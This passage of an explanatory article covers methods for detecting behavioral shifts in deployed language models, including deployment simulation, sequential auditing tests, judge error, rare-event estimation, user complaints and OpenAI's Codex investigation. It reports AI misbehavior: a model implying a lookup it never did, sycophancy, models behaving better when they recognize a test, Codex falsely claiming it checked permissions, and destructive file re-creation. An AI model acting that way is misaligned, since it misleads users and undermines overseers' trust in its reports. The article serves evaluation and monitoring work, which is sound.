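The largest forecasting error was for what the team calls "calculator hacking". Starting with GPT-5.1, the model sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had looked something up. The forecast for this behavior in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low.

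To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from its own time in service. The users' messages were the same as in deployment, so any remaining difference had to come from how the team generated the replies. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects its sampling software, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT, and says it has since dealt with the problem.

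That explanation also shows a limit of the method, which, like an offline evaluation, cannot reveal a fault in the production servers. But comparing a model's rates in production with its rates on the same messages elsewhere, as the researchers did here, could reveal such a fault, much like a check against a trusted copy.

The error on emotional reliance is more troubling for anyone hoping to prevent another GPT-4o. The simulation predicted a slight fall, but the real rate rose by a factor of two and a half. It also predicted a slight fall in replies that reinforce delusions, from 3.5 to 3.1 per 100,000, but they rose to 5.2. Reliance develops over many turns and the simulation replaces only one reply, but this may not explain the error, since the team reports that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

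Tools add a further difficulty because a coding agent's next step depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation, and an untested model should not act on live systems. For about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees used Codex, the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. A judge then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. Guessing would give 50%.

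Outsiders have no access to private conversations, but they can resample public ones. The team tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent ChatGPT data, and were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time. An outside auditor could therefore roughly rank misbehaviors by how common they are, but could not reliably detect a small change.

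### A test with a tolerance for harmless change

Even with a forecast rate, testers must decide how large a change should raise an alarm. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, build that decision into a sequential betting test like those described earlier. The test uses a behavior score, a function that rates each reply from 0 to 1 for a behavior such as toxicity. The tester sends each prompt to the old and new versions, and the test compares the distributions of the two versions' scores.

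A small neural network $\phi$ does the betting. It learns from earlier scores to give high values to scores typical of the old version and low values to those typical of the new one, always between −0.5 and 0.5. If the old version's reply to the next prompt scores $b$ and the new version's scores $b'$, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

$$S = \frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}.$$

If the old version gives a mild reply ($\phi = 0.1$) and the new one gives an insulting reply ($\phi = -0.1$), then with no tolerance ($\epsilon = 0$) the wealth grows by a factor of 1.2. As before, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20.

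The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the amount of change the tester will accept. Richter and colleagues measure the distance between two versions as the largest average value of $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$ that any permitted network could achieve. If that distance is at most $\epsilon$, the numerator averages at most $1 + \epsilon$. Since $1 + \epsilon$ is never more than $e^{\epsilon}$, the wealth cannot grow on average, so the 5% limit on false alarms holds for harmless changes as well as for no change.

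To try the test with its tolerance set to zero, the researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten checkpoints of each. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it detected the more damaged ones sooner. When the researchers compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

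They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on unrelated tasks, such as describing computer code, and its replies became more toxic. One of these models became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. The researchers set $\epsilon$ to 0.0038, the distance that changing only the sampling settings produces, and the test still detected all of the fine-tuned models. This choice is sensible because it ties the tolerance to a change that the team already considers harmless.

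In another trial, the tolerance was the distance produced by adding worked examples to a translation prompt. The test compared Llama 3 with Aya-23, a specialized multilingual model, and raised an alarm in nearly every run after 100 prompts. Aya-23's translations were much better, so a team would still have to check whether a detected shift was an improvement or a regression.

A few hundred prompts were enough because the toxicity prompts came from a collection designed to provoke toxic replies. On ordinary traffic, where most misbehavior is rare, the same test would need far more prompts. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test isn't designed to detect highly isolated changes, which general prompts may never trigger.

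### When the grader is wrong

An LLM judge makes two kinds of error, and both affect the rate. If it recognizes a share $\text{TPR}$ of the true cases and wrongly flags a share $\text{FPR}$ of the others, a true rate $p$ produces a measured rate of

$$m = \text{TPR} \cdot p + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - p).$$

Suppose 10% of a model's replies are sycophantic, and a judge correctly flags 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The measured rate is 12.5%. If the provider updates the judge and it now wrongly flags 7% of the other replies, the measured rate rises to 14.3%, although the model under test hasn't changed. False flags matter even more when the behavior is rare. If 10 replies in 100,000 are bad, and the judge flags 80% of them plus one good reply in a thousand, it flags about 108 replies, of which only 8 are bad. Doubling the number of bad replies would raise that total by only about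 7%.

A team that knows the two error rates can solve the equation for $p$. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates them together with the failure rate, using a small number of human labels and limits on how bad the judge can plausibly be. This reduces noise when labels are scarce but introduces a slight bias.

Graders change in practice. Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's scores on the Challenging Prompts because OpenAI had altered its graders since the original system card. The comparison model can change too. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI says it took the values for earlier models from their latest versions, which may not be the ones it first released. Keeping the old replies and regrading them whenever the grader changes ensures that the same grader scores both sides of every comparison.

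Keeping the same judge doesn't make its verdicts correct. GPT-5.5 scored low on hateful content, and OpenAI had to read the replies to discover that the cause was requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

A judge may also have the fault it is supposed to detect. A judge from the same family as the tested model may have learned from similar ratings to treat flattery as politeness, and a judge running on the same faulty servers may return corrupted verdicts. Both problems are easier to notice with a judge from another developer and a fixed set of human-labeled replies. Deception is harder to measure because several of OpenAI's definitions depend on the model's written reasoning. For example, a reply counts as "Fabricated facts" only if the reasoning shows that the model doubted what it told the user. If a later version leaves such doubts out of its reasoning, the measured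 rate falls even though the behavior continues.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave better when it identifies a prompt as a test in its reasoning. After OpenAI trained o3 to reason about rules against scheming, the model's rate of covert misbehavior in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautioned that part of the drop may have come from the model getting better at recognizing tests.

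OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) traces how this ability developed in o3. During training meant only to improve its capabilities, the share of replies to alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. A shift like that can distort a comparison between versions. If both versions misbehaved in 10% of the cases where they didn't recognize the test, and never when they did, the measured rate would fall from 9.8% to 7.9% and look like an improvement. But the distortion isn't automatic, since in some of the tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined, misbehavior stayed about as frequent while this kind of reasoning became more common.

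Using real conversations largely avoids the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior as tests or normal use. It labeled 99% to 100% of conventional test records as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of resampled ones. Many of the conversations it mislabeled involved students with homework or users trying out the model.

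### Behavior too rare for a sample

Detecting a doubling from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000 replies takes about 235,000 replies from each version, even with a perfect judge. For the most serious harms, any practical sample is too small. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, yet a large service would produce it regularly. OpenAI therefore recommends conventional tests for rare but severe harms.

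Importance sampling can reduce the number of replies needed. The tester samples replies from an altered model that misbehaves often, then weights each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, suppose a harmful reply has a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in a hundred under the altered one. Among 1,000 replies from the altered model, about 10 will be harmful, and each counts as 1/10,000 of a case. The estimate is $10 \times 0.0001 / 1{,}000$, or one in a million. Direct sampling would need millions of replies to establish a rate that low.

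In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create an altered version of the model by adjusting its internal values as it runs. Pernice and Aranguri interpolate between a small open model and a less safe variant, and report needing 30 times fewer replies than direct sampling. Both methods require more access than an ordinary customer has, and Angell and colleagues still rely on a fallible judge to recognize the harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that measures how often each of a modest number of queries produces the behavior, then extrapolates to the rate for the worst query that millions of users are likely to send.

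A provider can also choose more carefully which conversations to grade. If a lightweight classifier picks out the 1% of conversations that involve emotional distress, the provider can grade many of those and few of the rest, then weight the two groups by their true shares of traffic. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth grading. The provider still has to grade some of the other 99%, or it will miss harm in conversations the classifier didn't flag.

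### Dispositions nobody has imagined

Every method so far needs someone to name the behavior first. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that would have been hard to anticipate. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

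A program could have found this without the researcher's hunch. It would have both versions answer the same prompts, count every word in each set of replies, and list the words whose frequency had changed most. Suppose "goblin" appears in 40 of 100,000 replies from the old version and 110 of 100,000 from the new one, a rise of 175% and a difference of 5.7 standard errors. Dividing the 5% significance level by a vocabulary of 50,000 words sets the threshold at about 4.9 standard errors, so the program would flag the word. With only 10,000 replies from each version, the same rates would differ by 1.8 standard errors, and the program would miss the change.

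Word counts can't detect a change such as more praise or fewer caveats, which a model can express in many ways. The team can instead show a language model pairs of replies, one from each version, and ask it to propose differences. The team then tests each proposal on new pairs, using a judge that doesn't know which version wrote which reply. If the proposal is "the new version praises the user more", the judge picks the reply with more praise from each pair. With 20 proposals to test, the new version must win at least 65 of 100 pairs for chance to be an implausible explanation. Such a comparison, run on GPT-4o before April 24, 2025, might well have identified flattery as a difference even if no one had written a test for it.

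Deployment simulation includes an open-ended search of this kind, but it looks for misbehavior in the candidate's replies rather than differences between versions. According to Williams and colleagues, the search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. They ran it after the fact, and calculator hacking is the only new misbehavior they know of in ChatGPT over the period. One case is weak evidence of how often the search would miss something. For GPT-5.4, they examined about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. A behavior that occurs 2.86 times in 100,000 replies would turn up about 20 times in a sample of that size, and fewer than ten times in only one of 200 such samples. They conclude that no new kind of misbehavior was more common than that rate, assuming the search finds anything that occurs at least ten times.

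Finding a difference doesn't show whether it matters. In November, OpenAI did not find the goblin mentions especially alarming. They became much more frequent with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and a second investigation identified the "Nerdy" personality as a major source. This optional style produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, Nerdy replies mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies.

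OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins increased in almost the same proportion without that personality, and some of the resulting text ended up in the training data for later models. OpenAI withdrew the personality and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins immediately when they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt to suppress them.

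## User complaints as a detector

User complaints first led OpenAI to the goblin habit. Complaints cover every kind of task that people bring to a service, and the provider doesn't have to write a test first. But people complain about healthy services too, so a day's count means little until someone compares it with the usual number.

### How many complaints a fault adds

Suppose a service has a million sessions and an average of 100 routine complaints a day, and that one in a thousand sessions affected by a fault leads to an extra complaint. If people complain independently, the daily number of routine complaints follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, so it normally varies by about 10.

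A fault that affects 0.8% of sessions, the initial share in Anthropic's routing error of 2025, then adds 8 complaints a day, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary variation. At 16%, the peak share in that incident, the fault adds 160 and is obvious the same day. In general, the extra complaints on one day, measured in standard deviations, are

$$z = \frac{N f a}{\sqrt{N b}} = f a \sqrt{\frac{N}{b}},$$

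where $N$ is the number of sessions, $f$ is the share affected, $a$ is the chance that an affected session leads to an extra complaint, and $b$ is the routine number of complaints per session. For the two faults, $z$ is 0.8 and 16. A service with only 10,000 sessions a day would normally get one complaint, and the larger fault would add 1.6.

Adding up complaints over several days helps because the excess grows faster than the noise. With a long record of healthy days for comparison, the large service would have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller fault after about 12 days. The scored tests described earlier would take about eight months at 1,000 tests a day, because they sample a tiny part of the traffic, while complaints can come from any of the million sessions.

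Individual complaints are less informative than the total. During the smaller fault, 8 of the day's 108 complaints are about it, so an engineer who investigates one at random has a 7% chance of picking a relevant one. During the larger fault, the chance is 62%.

The provider also has to divide the number of complaints by the number of sessions. If use of the service doubles, routine complaints rise from 100 to 200 a day, and the raw count looks as if a fault had affected a tenth of the original traffic.

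### Why complaints mislead

Users are more likely to complain about faults that are easy to notice. They can easily recognize and report stray Thai characters, but not a slightly worse program design. If only one affected session in 20,000 leads to a complaint, a fault that affects 16% of sessions adds 8 complaints a day, the same number as the smaller fault in the example. Some dissatisfied users also leave without complaining, and can't add to later complaint counts.

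Complaints also prompt other complaints. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, the first user admitted having no solid evidence but cited similar posts on social media. Others agreed, and one pointed to a Reddit discussion with the same findings. If each complaint prompts half a further complaint on average, 100 spontaneous ones become 200 ($100 + 50 + 25 + \dots$). This can speed up detection of real faults by amplifying reports of them, but the total no longer indicates how many people have the problem.

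News, weekends and outages add more variation. If the daily count in the example varied by 30 instead of 10, detecting the smaller fault would take about 110 days instead of 12.

Users may complain more about an unchanged system because their expectations have risen or they are bringing it harder tasks. The first post in *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading* begins with "Maybe it's me" and compares Codex with rival products from Google and Anthropic. If those products improved, an unchanged Codex could seem worse.

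Users have no reason to report a fault they enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery. Other faults go unreported because users can't recognize them. Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, warned that novice developers would miss serious defects in Claude's code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*).

A provider can reduce some of the biases in user complaints by asking a random sample of users whether they got what they wanted from the session. This survey reaches people who would never write a complaint, although those who ignore the question may differ from those who answer. It doesn't help with faults that users enjoy or can't recognize.

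### OpenAI's Codex investigation

Complaints about Codex increased around September 15, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding. In *Severe regression in GPT-5 Codex performance* (2025), one user reported fewer coding mistakes but slow work and frequent error messages. Another said Codex claimed to have checked permissions when it hadn't. Ordinary monitoring can count error messages but can't count false claims like this one.

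Tibo reports that the team saw no immediate sign of a problem in its own use of Codex or in its main product metrics. OpenAI still assigned some of its best engineers to the complaints full time. It announced a plan in late October and published the findings a week later.

The day after the announcement, OpenAI released a better feedback command. Users could mark a session as a bug, a good result, a bad result or something else, and add a comment. Engineers could trace the conversation through OpenAI's systems to the exact hardware that had run the model. The engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

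The aim was to collect enough reports to spot an anomaly on any cluster of servers or type of hardware. If all 8 extra complaints in the invented example came from a cluster with 1% of the traffic, that cluster would get nine complaints in a day instead of its usual one. This would happen by chance about once in a million days. The same 8 complaints would not stand out in the total for the whole service.

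OpenAI also moved all its employees to the setup customers used and removed more than 60 feature flags, with plans to remove 80 more. A feature flag is a switch that lets engineers turn a change on or off, often for only some users. Sixty independent flags allow more than a billion billion combinations, far too many to test, and a fault may appear in only a few of them.

A separate team spent Monday to Friday proposing causes and testing them one at a time. OpenAI also trained statistical models to predict hourly user retention, a measure of whether people keep using the product. These models accounted for the language model, the Codex version, the operating system, the time of day, the cluster, the hardware and the customer's plan.

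This comparison can reveal a drop that is hard to see in the main metrics. Suppose 60% of a million users normally continue, but only 59% of the 5% served by old hardware do. The one-point drop among those 50,000 users is more than four standard errors, while overall retention falls by just 0.05 points, about one standard error. The comparison can still mislead if people on old hardware differ in some way that the model leaves out, so OpenAI also ran the same evaluations on each type of hardware.

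The investigation found several problems, none of them large enough to explain a steady decline.

| Problem | How OpenAI found or checked it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Some older hardware performed slightly worse | Evaluations on each type, with some support from the retention models | Removed the hardware |
| Summarizing a conversation repeatedly made the model less accurate | User feedback, then evaluations | Improved the summaries and added a warning |
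| A sampling bug made answers switch language mid-sentence | Inspection of the code, then a match with user reports | Began releasing a fix |
| After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted and re-created the file | User reports | Planned limits on risky sequences of edits |
| The model retried slow commands with longer and longer time limits | Individual feedback sessions | Work on later models |

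The summaries come from a feature called compaction. When a conversation nearly fills the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), Codex has the model summarize the conversation and continue from the summary. A second compaction may summarize the first summary. If each compaction kept 90% of the details that mattered, 73% would remain after three. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, automatic compaction reached the command-line version of Codex on the day GPT-5-Codex launched, so users who blamed the new model may sometimes have been noticing the effects of compaction. The share of sessions that used compaction also grew over time.

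The sampling bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Under the assumptions of the invented example, that would add 2.5 complaints a day, too few to notice in a count of all complaints. But an English answer that suddenly continues in Korean is so unusual that a few reports are enough to justify an investigation. Sorting complaints by symptom therefore helps in the same way as sorting them by hardware.

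Complaints about slowness seemed to contradict OpenAI's measurements, which showed that latency had improved. The retries offer a partial explanation. When a command times out and the agent tries again with a longer limit, the whole task can take longer even though each request to the model is fast.

OpenAI's engineers evaluated every Codex version from 0.40 onwards, the effect of web search, and two months of changes to the prompt, and none of these explained the complaints. They also reviewed more than 100 changes to the software that passes requests to the model and found two extra line breaks, which they concluded were harmless. Session length had stayed fairly steady, but users were connecting more external tools, and OpenAI advises keeping such setups minimal.

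This search was broad enough that the team probably didn't miss a large fault affecting most users. It is weaker evidence against small or local faults, because OpenAI didn't publish the size of its evaluations or the smallest drop they could detect.

OpenAI made further fixes in November. On the 6th it updated GPT-5-Codex to edit files more reliably and take fewer destructive actions. On the 24th it announced a change to even out how quickly customers used up their allowance. Before that change, an unlucky user's requests could miss the cache several times in a row, which gave that user much less use from the same plan.

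### The library-path fault

One fault was present in Codex throughout the investigation. John Zachary Fitch, a developer outside OpenAI, says he traced it in January 2026. He writes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that it first reached users on October 1, 2025, in version 0.43. It therefore can't have caused the September complaints, but it could have added to those in October.

Codex runs commands and programs on the user's computer. Many programs depend on shared libraries, and on some computers they find them using the settings LD_LIBRARY_PATH (on Linux) or DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH (on a Mac). An attacker can misuse these settings to load malicious code, so OpenAI made Codex delete them at startup. The commands that Codex ran then also lacked them. A program that couldn't find its fast mathematics library might switch to a slow one, or do its calculations on the main processor instead of the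 graphics chip, without reporting an error.

Fitch timed one calculation at 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, a factor of 11.3. He opened a public report, number 8945, on January 8, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the faulty release.

In the release notes for version 0.80, OpenAI confirmed the cause and thanked Fitch for his "detailed investigation and write-up". In the text of the fix, OpenAI cites both his report and an earlier one, number 8472, so he may not have been the first to report the missing settings. OpenAI also says there that the protection was a precaution, not a response to a known security problem. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed some of Fitch's other claims.

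| Fitch's account | OpenAI's public record |
|---|---|
| Codex removed the library settings from the commands it ran | OpenAI confirms this |
| Affected work ran 11 to 300 times slower | OpenAI gives "10x+" |
| He "shipped the upstream fix" | OpenAI credits him with the investigation and write-up, not the code |
| OpenAI's team "investigated for weeks" and missed the cause | Tibo describes a dedicated team working from Monday to Friday on complaints about Codex in general |
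| The fault was the main obstacle to Codex controlling subagents | OpenAI's fix and release notes make no such connection |

Michael Bolin wrote the fix, according to *Agent IDE*, a public copy of the Codex code. Fitch gives no timings for the higher slowdowns, of 100 to 300 times, in programs that use Nvidia graphics chips. Another version of *Ghost in the Codex Machine* leaves out the criticism of OpenAI's team and mentions only the team's conclusion. The central finding is well supported, but the fault affected only people whose programs relied on these settings, so it probably doesn't overturn OpenAI's conclusion.

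It does expose a gap in the October evaluations. They covered the versions just before and after the change, so they probably either included no task that depended on the settings or didn't measure how long commands took. The protection was also switched off in debug builds, which programmers use to look for faults. The most likely complaint, that Codex felt slow, resembled many others. The retries OpenAI saw in some sessions would fit a command that had become ten times slower, but neither OpenAI nor Fitch has shown a connection.

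Fitch's test for the fault needs no statistics. It prints the two settings in an ordinary terminal and again from a command that Codex runs, and the results should match. OpenAI could run such a test before every release. The company fixed the fault by removing the protection from the command-line program. It suggested that a later version might delete the settings for Codex itself but pass them on to other programs.

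### The dispute over deliberate degradation

Some users believe that providers make their models worse on purpose. In *Severe regression in GPT-5 Codex performance*, a user asked Codex whether its intelligence was being "metered" because of heavy use. The answer was no, but a model's answer isn't reliable evidence of how the company runs its servers. *Codex is rapidly degrading* raises the suspicion that OpenAI restricted the model's reasoning to push customers towards newer models.

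The suspicion was strongest during Claude Code's decline in spring 2026. Demand for Claude had grown quickly, and Anthropic had limited use at peak hours, so many customers thought it was saving computing power by lowering quality. Some canceled their subscriptions. Nolan reports that Anthropic acknowledged the strain on its infrastructure but denied deliberately degrading its models. It attributed the decline to the technical causes in its postmortem, described earlier.

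One of those causes, the lower default for reasoning effort, was a deliberate choice, so the two sides partly disagree about what counts as deliberate degradation. A company can openly accept slightly worse answers to get faster ones without secretly rationing quality.

Measuring a decline does little to show whether it was deliberate. Kennedy said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Even if that figure is right, either a bug or a secret policy could have caused the drop. Either could also produce complaints, and if both are equally likely to do so, no number of complaints changes the odds between them.

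A user's own logs can sometimes show which model produced a reply. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user noticed one afternoon in February that Codex had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging, and the record of a completed reply listed GPT-5.2 as the model. This is much better evidence than an impression, but it doesn't explain why the model changed. A follow-up message mentions verification through an OpenAI page on cybersecurity, so a safety restriction is one possibility. Such logs also depend on the provider labeling the model correctly, and they wouldn't show a change in how the servers run that model.

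Changes to settings can look like rationing too. On April 23, 2026, OpenAI changed Codex so that accepting a new model reset the reasoning level to that model's default. A user who had chosen a high level for the old model could get less reasoning after upgrading without knowing why.

Outsiders can test specific suspicions. If a provider lowers quality when its servers are busy, the same tasks should succeed less often at peak hours. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% would take about 1,040 tasks, each run once at a busy hour and once at a quiet one, if the results disagreed as often as in the earlier example of paired tests. At $2 to $3 a run, that costs roughly $4,200 to $6,200. If a provider restricts reasoning, the model should use fewer reasoning tokens on identical prompts. Codex has included the reasoning token count in its machine-readable output since version 0.125. A newer model might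 use fewer tokens because it is more efficient, so the tester also has to score the answers.

Even a clear result would not prove intent, because a load-balancing fault could also make answers worse at busy times. Proof would have to come from the company's internal records, such as the history of its server settings and the written reasons for each change. An independent auditor could compare those records with the dates of any measured decline. The public evidence so far supports accidental faults and some trade-offs made openly, but it does not establish secret rationing. However, customers can't verify a denial without the records, and a shortage of computing power gives a provider a motive to ration.

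### From a report to a diagnosis

An engineer can't do much with a report that a model feels worse. A useful report contains the request or session identifier, the time, the software version, the settings, what the user asked for and what went wrong. The engineer can then work through these steps:

1. Look up the identifier in the logs to find the model, server, hardware and feature flags behind the reply.
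2. Run the same request many times on that server and on a healthy one. If it fails in 8 of 20 runs on the first and 1 of 20 on the second, chance would produce so large a difference only about 2% of the time.
3. Change one condition at a time and remove everything that isn't needed for the failure, until a short example remains.
4. Search the logs for the same pattern to estimate how many other sessions it affects.
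5. Keep the example as a permanent test, so that the fault can't return unnoticed.

Repeated attempts are necessary because many faults are intermittent. If a fault affects 5% of requests, 20 attempts will miss it 36% of the time, and 59 are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. When the failure happens every time, one report may be enough, as with the library settings. Fitch supplied the cause, a short example and timings, and OpenAI had a fix within a day or so.

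While a coding agent is working well, users can save a few finished tasks with the original code, exact prompt and settings, run each several times, and keep the results. If the agent later seems worse, they can run the tasks again and compare. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, the first user believed that neither the code nor the way of working had changed, but had no saved tasks to compare. The user later had Anthropic's Opus 4.8 review the work, and it found serious faults. The review may show that the work was poor, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 had done better a few weeks before.

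Privacy limits what users can share in public, because a session can contain a company's unpublished code, passwords or personal details. OpenAI couldn't accept session identifiers on the forum for this reason, so a member of its support staff asked people in the thread to email them. Other users then couldn't check whether they had the same fault. Privacy controls also slowed Anthropic's investigation in 2025.

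Providers can investigate complaints in part without reading conversations. Hardware type, software version, waiting times and retry counts are enough to compare complaint rates between groups of servers. Engineers need the text only to reproduce a specific failure, and they can ask the user for permission to read it or for an artificial example that fails in the same way. But users who agree to share their sessions may not be typical, and companies with confidential code are likely to refuse.

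Users also need enough information to check a fix. Support staff said in the GPT-5.5 thread that OpenAI had released a fix, but didn't say what had changed or when. One user asked for the date, since no new version of Codex seemed to have come out. Others reported that the agent was still getting stuck, and the user who started the thread couldn't tell whether anything had improved.
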